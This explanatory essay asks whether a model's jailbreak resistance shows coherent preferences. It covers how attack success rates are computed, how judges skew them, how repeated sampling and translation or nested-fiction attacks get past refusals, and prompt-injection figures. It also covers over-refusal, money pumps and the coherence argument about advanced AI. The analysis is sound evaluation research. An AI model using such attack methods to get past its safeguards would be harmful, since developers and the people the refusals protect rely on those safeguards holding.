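# Whether jailbreak resistance measures preference coherence at all

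## What do a jailbreak test and a preference test each record?

Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, like those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Jailbreak resistance is how reliably the model keeps refusing when an adversary changes the wording or setting of the request. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often it complies. A separate line of research concerns preference coherence, which is whether a model's choices among outcomes fit one stable ordering. A model that picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X does not have coherent preferences.

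Whether jailbreak resistance is evidence of coherent preferences depends on what each kind of test records. The inference draws on an analogy with people. Someone who can be argued out of a commitment by any change of phrasing probably has no firm view on the matter, while someone who keeps to it under pressure seems to know what they want. Similarly, a model that keeps refusing a request however it is reworded appears to have settled preferences.

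### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a network to predict text from a large and varied collection of writing, then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Safety training is further fine-tuning, in which people or another model judge which of several replies is better. When a request is harmful, they choose the refusal, and training makes such refusals more probable. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) use the term "restricted behaviours" for the things a model has learned to avoid in *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why safety training fails.

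Refusal training also makes models turn down harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones, as *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes. Developers train against this over-refusal too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards replies to harmless prompts with the average of two scores, one from a model that favours helpful answers and one from a judge that checks whether the reply is a refusal. So somebody decides which requests the model should refuse, and training pushes the model towards refusing those and answering the rest.

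Many commercial services, however, also run a classifier, a separate program that can stop a request before the model has written a reply. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The classifier stopped 794 of them, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. A tester who counted only whether the user got an answer would attribute about twice as many refusals to the model as it wrote.

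### How a jailbreak test reaches its percentage

A jailbreak test needs a set of restricted requests, a way of altering them, and a judge. Wei and colleagues started with 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models, and added 317 more that neither company's leading model at the time would answer. An attack takes a request P and submits a modified version P'. The judge then labels the reply as a refusal, an on-topic response to P, or unclear. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise have the judge compare the reply with the original request, never the altered one, because the alteration may have made the text unrecognisable on the surface.

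A jailbreak test records an attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the restricted behaviour under a stated attacker, budget and judge. Suppose a tester writes 5 altered versions of each of 10 restricted requests, making 50 attempts. The judge marks 6 replies as successes, 4 of them on one request and 1 each on two others. The rate per attempt is 6 in 50, or 12%. The rate per request is 3 in 10, or 30%, if a request counts as broken when any version of it works. Both figures are correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name suggests a rate per attempt, but published rates are usually per request, and papers differ in how they combine attempts into a result for each request.

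The gap can be much wider than in the toy case. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 gives both figures for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material the model processes for a user. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

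Simple probability explains most of this. If each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance, even if the attacker's skill stays the same.

An attacker may not need to alter the request at all. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and found that 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Newer models are also inconsistent. Jordan took prompts that six current models had refused, leaving out the openly harmful ones, and asked each again four times in fresh conversations. Every model both refused and answered some prompts, with the number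 of such prompts ranging from 9 to 144 per model. A refusal test samples a probability of refusing, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the probability is close to one.

The measured attack success rate depends on the judge at least as much as on the attack budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when another language model checked whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies picked out for review had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor a meaningful jailbreak. The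 judge that gives lower numbers also changes with the attack, so one can't simply trust the lower score. For an attack built on nested fiction, the third judge found no successes, while the language-model judge found a success rate of 37.3%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used judges, attributes such differences partly to the judges' different definitions of success.

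Even a judge of fixed overall accuracy can make two equally resistant models look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a case where the true attack success rate, α, is 0.5 for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. It follows that the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap, which is large enough for a paper to report as its main evidence that one model is safer.

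A model that refuses everything will have a low attack success rate, so careful testers also report over-refusal. They measure it the same way, but with harmless requests. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform, uses prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If a model refuses 3 out of 20 such prompts, its over-refusal rate is 15%. Jordan's figures for the six current models range from 0.4% to 2.8% on an older set of this kind and from 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer, harder one, so this rate also depends on both the model and the test set.

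Scoring a jailbreak test also requires someone to decide what counts as a refusal and which requests are harmful. Under the labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a reply that sounds helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted is a refusal. The training judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* looks for direct refusals, with phrases such as an apology for being unable to help, and might well not count the same reply. The line between harmful and harmless requests is no clearer. *Blind Refusal* concerns requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules, which a model arguably should not refuse even though they involve rule-breaking. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from one published test with OpenAI's policy, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly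 allowed.

### How a preference test works

In a preference test, the model chooses between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer, allowing only a single letter as the reply. The replies are stated preferences, because the model's choice changes nothing in the world.

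A smaller case has three possible outcomes for an empty plot of land: a library, a park or a car park. The tester puts each of the three pairs to the model 20 times, ten times in one order and ten times in the other. The order is swapped because some models tend to pick whichever option is listed first, which could otherwise look like a preference for the library. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome in a pair ten times.

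Suppose the model picks the library over the park 16 times out of 20, the park over the car park 15 times, and the library over the car park 19 times. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has terms for describing these results.

A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. Here the model prefers the library to the park, meaning that it chooses the library much more often.

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference differs from a gap, where the agent cannot compare the options. If one of two jobs offers slightly more money, someone otherwise indifferent between them will take it, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. A forced choice hides this difference. If a model picks each option ten times, that might reflect indifference, a gap, or a habit of picking the first option.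 Mazeika and colleagues use how decisively a model chooses as a proxy for completeness, but they concede that a random arrangement of preferences could also produce decisive choices.

Preferences are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. The model's choices among the library, park and car park are transitive. Had it picked the car park over the library 14 times out of 20, the three choices would have formed a cycle, with no best option. Decision theorists worry about cycles because a trader could exploit them through a series of swaps known as a money pump. Mazeika and colleagues drew random groups of three outcomes and computed how often the choices formed a cycle. A model choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, they report a rate under 1%.

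A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome always has the higher one. If the list of outcomes is finite, such a function exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters so far, so the library, park and car park could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and −7.

Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues fit a statistical version in which each outcome's utility varies around an average. The probability of choosing x over y then depends on the distance between their averages relative to the noise. In the toy case, with the noise in every comparison set to 1, choosing the library over the park 80% of the time implies a distance of 0.84, and choosing the park over the car park 75% of the time implies 0.67. The sum of these distances predicts that the model should choose the library over the car park about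 94% of the time. It did so 19 times out of 20, or 95%, so one set of average utilities accounts for all three pairs. Mazeika and colleagues take a good fit of this sort, over hundreds of outcomes, as their main evidence of coherence.

The most demanding condition concerns risk. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and an agent has *expected utility* preferences if it values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

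U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

Suppose the library has a utility of 1 and the car park 0, and the model is indifferent between getting the park for certain and a 70% chance of the library (with the car park otherwise). The park then has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of the park or the car park has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of the library, with the car park otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4. A model that chose the even chance over the 40% chance would break the expected utility condition, although its ranking of the three certain outcomes would still be free of cycles.

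### The two records side by side

| | Jailbreak test | Preference test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester asks | A request the model should refuse | Which of two outcomes the model prefers |
| What varies | The wording or setting of the request, and the number of tries | The pair on offer, the order of the options, and the number of repeats |
| Who supplies the right answer | The developer's policy, as the test's author and judge interpret it | Nobody, for any single choice; only the pattern can fail |
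| What a perfect score means | No attack obtained restricted content within the budget | One ordering, or one utility function, accounts for all the choices |

The most important difference, shown in the third row, is that a judge can mark each reply in a jailbreak test as right or wrong without seeing the others, but can't mark a single answer in a preference test for coherence. If the model says it prefers the car park to the library, the tester learns something about its preferences but nothing yet about whether they are coherent. Reversing every choice in a preference test would leave the coherence score unchanged, whereas reversing every reply in a perfect jailbreak record would mean the model had complied with every attempt.

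If we treat each request in a jailbreak test as a choice between answering and refusing, the test gives some evidence about preferences. The tester puts the same choice to the model many times in different words, and we would expect an agent with a definite preference between the two to respond steadily. But a test with 50 requests yields 50 separate pairs. It never compares answering one request with answering another, so there are no groups of three options in which a cycle could appear. A model would pass the cycle check whether it refused all 50, answered all 50, or reliably refused 30 and reliably answered the other 20. The only inconsistency the test can show is within a request, when the model refuses one version and answers another. Even that counts against coherence only if both versions present the model with the same two options.

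## Can a model have either property without the other?

A prompt's content is what a full answer would give the user, and its wording is how the user asks for it. A request for a guide to forging cheques has the same content whether it is written in formal English, slang or Welsh. To state both properties exactly, let R be the set of contents that the developer restricts.

- A model is *resistant* if it refuses every prompt whose content is in R.
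- A model is *coherent* if there is one ordering of contents such that, whenever the model chooses content a over content b, a stands at least as high as b.

Real models only approximate these conditions, but the strict versions make the logic easier to see. Resistance constrains only how the model responds to prompts in R. The definition of coherence doesn't mention R, and any preference ordering satisfies it, including one that ranks forging cheques highest. To prove that neither property implies the other, we need one possible model that is resistant but incoherent, and one that is coherent but not resistant.

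### Four possible models

Suppose R contains two items, the forging guide and a recipe for a poison. A tester asks the model for each item in 50 different wordings, which makes 100 attempts. The tester also picks three permitted tasks: writing a poem, translating a letter and checking a sum. For each pair of tasks, the tester asks the model 20 times which one it would rather do.

| Model | Successful attempts | Chose poem over letter | Chose letter over sum | Chose poem over sum |
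|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant only | 0 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Coherent only | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Both | 0 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Neither | 60 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The resistant-only model never provides restricted content, yet it prefers the poem to the letter, the letter to the sum and the sum to the poem. A developer could produce this combination by training refusals on two topics very thoroughly without affecting how the model chooses among harmless tasks. The coherent-only model answers everything, as a model might if its developer taught it to follow instructions and skipped safety training. If the tester added the restricted items to the pairs, and the model always put the poison recipe above the poem and the forging guide below the sum, it would still have a consistent ordering of all five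 items.

A model that refuses every request, harmful or not, also gets a perfect score on the jailbreak test, but it refuses even to say whether it would rather write the poem or translate the letter. Because it never chooses between tasks, it never makes an incoherent choice, and its record is compatible with all six ways to rank three tasks without ties.

Even if a model answers harmless requests, we learn how it ranks very few pairs of options from a perfect record of resisting jailbreaks. For example, 50 restricted contents, 50 permitted ones, and refusal make 101 options, or 5,050 pairs. If the model refuses all 50 restricted requests in every wording, we learn that it ranks refusal above each of the 50 restricted contents, which covers about 1% of the pairs.

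Jailbreak resistance and preference coherence could be correlated even though neither entails the other. Tall people usually weigh more, for example, though being tall doesn't entail being heavy. Only measurement could establish whether resistant models also tend to be coherent, and if they do, the reason must lie in how developers build them.

### A fixed ban is compatible with coherent choice

One might suspect that firm refusal actually counts against coherence, since a ban ignores how good the banned option is. It doesn't, as long as the ban is fixed. Consider a model that follows this rule:

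1. Strike every banned option off the menu.
2. Choose the highest-ranked option that remains.
3. If nothing remains, refuse.

Suppose the model ranks the forging guide first, then the poem, the letter and the sum, and a ban covers the guide. It picks the poem when offered the guide, the poem and the letter, picks the letter when offered the guide and the letter, and refuses when offered only the guide. A model with no ban would make the same choices if its utilities were 3 for the poem, 2 for the letter, 1 for the sum, 0 for refusing and −1 for the guide. For any ranking and any fixed list of banned options, moving the banned options below refusal and leaving the others where they are gives an ordering that produces the same choices, so the choices contain no cycle.

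A guard is any mechanism that blocks an output without changing how the model ranks outcomes. A perfect guard can be combined with any ranking, so the tester cannot tell from these choices whether the model ranks the guide first or last.

An absolute ban fits a complete and transitive ordering but conflicts with continuity, an assumption of expected utility theory. Under continuity, no outcome is so bad that an agent would reject every chance of it, however small. With the utilities above, a gamble with a 90% chance of the poem and a 10% chance of the guide has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6, which is higher than the 2 from getting the letter for certain. An absolute ban would rule out that gamble, even if the chance of the guide were one in a million. No finite utility for the guide would rule out every such gamble, because the gamble is always better than the letter when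 the chance of the guide is small enough.

The more serious problem arises when the ban depends on wording. Suppose it blocks the guide when the user asks for it plainly but not when the user describes it another way. The model then picks the letter over the guide under the plain wording, the guide over the poem under the other wording, and, as before, the poem over the letter. These choices form a cycle, even though the model's underlying ranking stayed orderly and only the list of banned options changed. Whether an adversary could exploit the cycle as a money pump is a separate question.

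A ban that sometimes fails has this effect only if the model ranks the banned option above another available option. If the model had ranked the guide last, it would have picked the poem whether or not the ban worked.

Real guards' scores depend on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests Llama Guard 3, a model that scores whether a text is safe, by replacing a stock refusal with other ways of declining. The average score barely moved, from 0.999 to between roughly 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1, but the averages hid large differences on individual prompts. For each rephrasing listed, the score on at least one prompt differed from that of the original refusal by more than 0.94.

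### The requirement that the two properties share

The cycle above arose because the model treated one option as two. This broke the principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call invariance, which requires that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They remark that the principle is so basic that theorists assume it when they describe the options, and never state it as an axiom to test. For instance, assigning the library a utility of 3 assumes that the library has a single place in the ranking, however anyone describes it.

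People readily violate invariance. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman review, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 people dying during surgery and 66 dead after five years, while none die during radiation and 78 are dead after five years. Of those who read the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients.

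These reversals can also lead people to make choices that are worse by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions about bets to make together, and 73% chose a combination that left them $10 worse off than another would have, whether they won or lost. Only 3% chose the better one. When other respondents saw the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

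One remedy would be to translate every problem into a standard form before evaluating it. Tversky and Kahneman note that listeners do this with language, quickly forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive, but that people don't do the same with choices. A model that worked out the content of each request and decided on that alone would be immune to jailbreaks that change only the wording. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike to related inputs, has a similar aim.

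A jailbreak by rewording is a violation of invariance, so here the two properties do overlap. But an attack success rate is a poor measure of invariance. Suppose a model refuses a request in a share q of its possible wordings. If we draw two wordings at random, the chance that the model refuses one and answers the other is

2q(1 − q).

The chance that a model treats two randomly chosen wordings of a request differently is zero if it always refuses or always answers. The chance is 18% if the model refuses either 90% or 10% of wordings. A model that goes from refusing 10% of wordings to refusing 50% becomes much more resistant, but its chance of treating two wordings differently rises from 18% to 50%. Lower attack success means greater consistency only once the model already refuses most wordings.

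The overlap is also narrow. A jailbreak test covers only the decision to answer or refuse, so it does not measure whether a change of wording would alter the model's choice between a library and a car park. It looks only for changes from refusing to answering, because an attacker has no use for a rewording that makes a model refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) sets up a test for the opposite error, in which a model accepts one harmless phrasing and refuses a near-equivalent. The test uses five paraphrases of each starting prompt, made by changing the vocabulary, the level of formality or the strength of a keyword.

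### When a new wording makes a new option

A defender of the model could reply, often correctly, that two wordings are sometimes two different options, so treating them differently isn't incoherent. For example, a model that answers a question about dangerous doses when the user mentions a hospital ward, but not when the user mentions a grudge, is responding to a relevant difference in the situation.

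A tester can find out whether a model is responding to a claim about the asker or to its wording by varying the wording while keeping the claim fixed. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) did this on a small scale with models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. The models refused more often when a request opened by saying it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. On a Llama model, the original and reworded lawyer statements produced 11 and 12 refusals out of 200, which suggests that the claim mattered and its phrasing didn't. On another model, Apertus, rewording the statement raised refusals from 34 to 57. The claim still increased refusals, but the phrasing clearly had an effect of its own.

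Without some limit, this defence would excuse any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued from the observation, which others made before him, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. In a reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explains how to construct such a function. It assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to every other action, where a "situation" is the entire history of the world up to that point. The agent then maximizes utility perfectly, even if all it does is twitch on the floor.

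The same construction makes every jailbroken model count as coherent. If a model refuses the forging guide in English but supplies it in Welsh, we can say that it values refusing in English and answering in Welsh. The construction also works for the model whose choices among the poem, the letter and the sum formed a cycle. Suppose we count "the poem when the alternative is the letter" and "the poem when the alternative is the sum" as different options, and do the same for the other two tasks. The three tasks become six options, each of which appears in only one pair. Every pattern of choices, including a cycle, then fits some ordering, so no model could fail a test of coherence.

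The claim that a model is coherent becomes testable again if the tester decides, before seeing the model's choices, which differences between outcomes count. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Tversky and Kahneman ask whether the decision maker would, on reflection, see two descriptions as the same problem. For jailbreaks, a workable rule is that two prompts offer the same options if a full answer would give the same content to the same kind of asker for the same apparent purpose. Language, spelling and rhyme then make no difference, but a credible statement about the asker's job still can. Under this rule, no utility function can explain a model that refuses to give the forging guide in English but gives it in Welsh, because the guide would have to rank both below and above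 refusal. Fictional settings are harder to classify. A story that only mentions a forgery has different content from a usable guide, even if the two requests share most of their words.

Grace argues instead that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on those an observer could invent to fit its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings it paid extra for. An observer could say that the program just likes agreeing to things. But if it acts on preferences for better gym access and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is incoherent, and there is some pressure on it or its makers to fix this.

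If we apply Grace's view to jailbreaks, whether resistance measures preference coherence depends on whether something inside the model ranks contents. She allows that an agent's "preferences" might instead be a list matching situations to actions, or a set of feelings about options with added prohibitions. She also concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Any of these arrangements could produce the same attack success rate.

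### How steady refusals are when nobody is attacking

Several studies have found a good deal of instability in models' refusals under ordinary variation, even without an attacker. A successful jailbreak therefore may not be a departure from otherwise stable behaviour.

Randomness alone accounts for some of the variation in whether a model refuses a request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, repeating each with identical wording under 20 settings that combined four levels of randomness with five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Part of this is measurement error. With the randomness turned off, 5% to 12% of requests still got more than one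 label, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and to an inconsistent judge.

Most of the remaining instability appeared where the right answer is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. An agent close to indifferent between answering and refusing would behave much like this, so these changes needn't conflict with a stable ordering. But a tester who rewords a request and gets a different reply should check, as a baseline, how often the reply changes when the original wording is repeated.

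Among the four models in Larsen's results, the one that refused most often was also the least consistent. Qwen 3 8B refused in 92.5% of replies, and its label changed on 27.7% of requests, both the highest figures of the four. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest figures, at 78.5% and 18.4%. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

Those are small models. Jordan re-asked six current models the prompts they had refused. Depending on the model, 1.6% to 13.6% of those prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Larsen's because Jordan used milder prompts and fewer repeats.

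Translation is a cleaner test of invariance because it changes the words and is supposed to preserve the content. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini, a recent small model from OpenAI, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of them in each of the nine combinations, so its refusal rate was nearly invariant. A Mistral model's rate varied more. According to the study, a drop in refusals doesn't by itself mean that a safeguard has failed, because a model can refuse less often without giving unsafe help.

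*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a much larger effect, in a surprising direction. The researchers translated a published set of adversarial prompts, focusing mainly on long role-play framings, and found that refusals rose in several languages. In Bengali they rose by 27.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 41.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model rated 99.7% of the translations as keeping the original intent, so poor translation is an unlikely cause. Even the replies that weren't refusals scored as less harmful than in English. The researchers think the models were worse at following a long role-play in these languages. The models therefore look more resistant on a jailbreak test in Bengali, seemingly because they are less competent in it, but they fail a test of invariance because their refusals change with the language.

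Harmless requests show similar variation. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models, most of them now old, on judging whether texts were offensive, and varied how strictly the prompt demanded an answer. Models tended to refuse more when the prompt left them free not to answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing 74% of the time. The same change made almost no difference when the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The topic must explain part of the result, because the looser prompt, though arguably a different request, gave models the same permission to decline in both tasks.

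### Wording and permitted choices

Refusals are only one kind of decision. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether context changes what models buy. Across about 140,000 trials, 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before each choice suggested either pleasure or practicality. For example, the shopper might be treating themselves after a small reward or making an ordinary purchase.

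Every model chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Bigger models weren't reliably steadier, and Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the 4B version. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect. A model could be swayed by these cues and still have a perfect record on a jailbreak test, because those tests measure whether a model refuses prohibited requests, and choosing a jam isn't prohibited.

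How much of this effect violates invariance depends on whether the cues only redescribe the same choice. Several look like reasons to choose differently. A shopper who is "considering an upgrade" wants something different from one who needs a replacement "without overpaying", and a good assistant should respond to that. Sun and colleagues intended the cues to leave the product's usefulness unchanged, but they say that one type effectively tells the model how to approach the purchase, and they suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants. The source of payment, a gift card or a current account, comes closest to pure redescription, since the shopper keeps any unspent balance in both cases. This cue had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the cue about a treat.

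The choices also varied systematically with price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price with quality fixed cut premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality with price fixed raised them by 44. The cues had the most effect where a model had been nearly undecided without them. Tipping a close decision is a smaller departure from a stable ordering than overturning a strong preference, and the average effect combines both kinds of change.

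## Is a jailbreak a kind of money pump?

A jailbreak and a money pump both lead a decision-maker to an outcome it seemingly should have avoided. If they were versions of the same trick, a model that resisted jailbreaks would probably resist money pumps too, and its resistance to jailbreaks would be evidence that its preferences contain no cycles.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay at least one cent to move to an option it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

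| Trade | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 cent | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | C and 1 cent | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B and 1 cent | A | 3 cents |

The agent accepts each swap because it prefers what it receives to what it gives up. After the third, it has A again and three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost it $3. The trader doesn't need to lie, because the agent knows what it is getting each time.

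This counts as exploitation because the agent prefers having A and the three cents to having A alone, so it ends up worse off by its own ranking. Paying to end up back at the start isn't enough, because, as Grace notes, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back may simply have wanted to visit Paris. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a cycle of preferences among an apple, a pear and a quince. If the agent wants all three fruits and money can also buy fruit, losing the cents means it can buy less fruit.

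### Who loses in a jailbreak

When a jailbroken model supplies a guide to forging cheques, the people who accept the cheques lose, and so does the developer whose policy failed. The model loses by its own ranking only if it ranked refusing above complying in that situation. A jailbreak test can't establish that ranking, because it records only that the model complied.

The model may have ranked refusing higher but misunderstood the request, for example by mistaking a usable guide for a film prop. It then ends up with an outcome it ranks lower, but because of a false belief, like a victim of fraud. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that people usually exploit each other in ways like this, including through false information, economic power and threats. Perfectly ordered preferences don't protect against any of these methods.

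Alternatively, the model may have ranked complying higher all along, and a guard that normally blocked the guide failed. In that case the model gained by its own ranking. Or its ranking of the two options may change with the wording. That would be incoherent, but there would then be no single ranking by which to judge that the model lost.

A trader could, however, pump a model whose ban depends on wording. The model in the earlier example ranks the forging guide first, then the poem, then the letter, and its ban blocks the guide only when someone describes it plainly. Suppose its next task is the letter, and it can pay to switch tasks. It pays a cent to switch to the poem, and another to switch to the guide, described indirectly. The trader then describes the guide plainly, the ban takes effect, and the model pays a third cent to return to the letter.

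A jailbreaker would stop after the second trade, because they would already have the guide. The pump continues only if the ban fails and then works. If the ban always failed, the attack success rate would be 100%, but the pump would still end, as it would if the ban always worked.

Jailbreak resistance also doesn't stop a money pump that uses only permitted tasks. A trader could lead the resistant-only model around its cycle of preferences among the poem, the letter and the sum without making a request it has learned to refuse.

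### The coherence argument

Even if a jailbreak isn't a money pump, the same pressure might make AI less vulnerable to both. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, developed what is often called the coherence argument. In Bales's reconstruction, the first premise is that if an agent violates any axiom of expected utility theory, someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way, because its developers will have put so much work into making it competent. The conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. If so, one might take growing resistance to attacks as a sign of progress towards coherence.

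The first premise fails for at least one axiom, continuity, which an absolute ban violates. Bales shows that an agent with such a ban would pay a fixed amount, such as a penny, to remove any risk of the banned outcome, however small. That may be a poor trade, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the payment removes a real risk. Nobody has found a money pump that works against a model with such a ban.

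Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the argument also fails to show that preferences must be complete. A money pump of the kind above exploits cyclic preferences, so at most it gives an agent reason to have acyclic ones. An agent can avoid cycles and still be unable to compare many of its options, and no utility function can represent such an agent's preferences.

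One can try to build a money pump that exploits these gaps. Suppose someone can't compare a teaching job with a nursing job, and still can't if the teaching job pays $100 less. They swap an offer of the original teaching job for the nursing job, then swap that for the teaching job at $100 less. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a worse offer than they started with.

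Thornley's answer is never to choose an option that you rank below one you have already turned down. The person has given up the original teaching job, so they refuse the lower-paid version and keep the nursing job. This avoids the loss without requiring them to decide whether teaching is better than nursing. John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, had suggested trading only for something you definitely prefer. That also prevents the pay cut, but Thornley notes that it can make the agent miss a gain. If the person could only get a better-paid teaching job by first taking the nursing job, they would refuse the first swap and never get the better-paid job.

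Thornley's policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. The agent must also remember what it turned down, which a language model that starts each conversation afresh can't do across conversations unless someone supplies a record. The policy shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid exploitation, but it doesn't show that current models do.

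In the comments on Thornley's post, Rohin Shah offered a short theorem. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can take money from it by leading it through a series of worlds and back, its preferences can't contain a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it proved only acyclicity, and Shah agreed that it assumed completeness. They eventually agreed that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximizer if it has complete preferences and never settles for a result that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving completeness unstated.

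The commenter Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on one. Jan Kulveit replied to Habryka that no real agent has complete preferences, because working them out takes computation, and Habryka accepted this. David Johnston added that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to fill the gaps in its preferences carefully, but filling them arbitrarily could make its preferences intransitive. Pressure towards completeness could therefore create the cycles that money pumps exploit.

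Nuño Sempere proposed a system trained to do nothing when its situation is unlike anything in its training. A language model built this way might do well on a jailbreak test because many attacks look unfamiliar. Its refusals would then come from gaps in its preferences, the opposite of what we would expect from the coherence argument.

Thornley seems to be right about the logic. Even if resisting jailbreaks showed that nobody could money-pump a model, we could infer only that the model avoids certain losses, and an agent with many gaps in its preferences can avoid those losses too.

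### What a developer has reason to repair

The coherence argument's second premise, that AI will avoid exploitation, is also doubtful. Bales compares AI systems with company boards, which face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be transitive, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Boards like this survive, presumably because few people can exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

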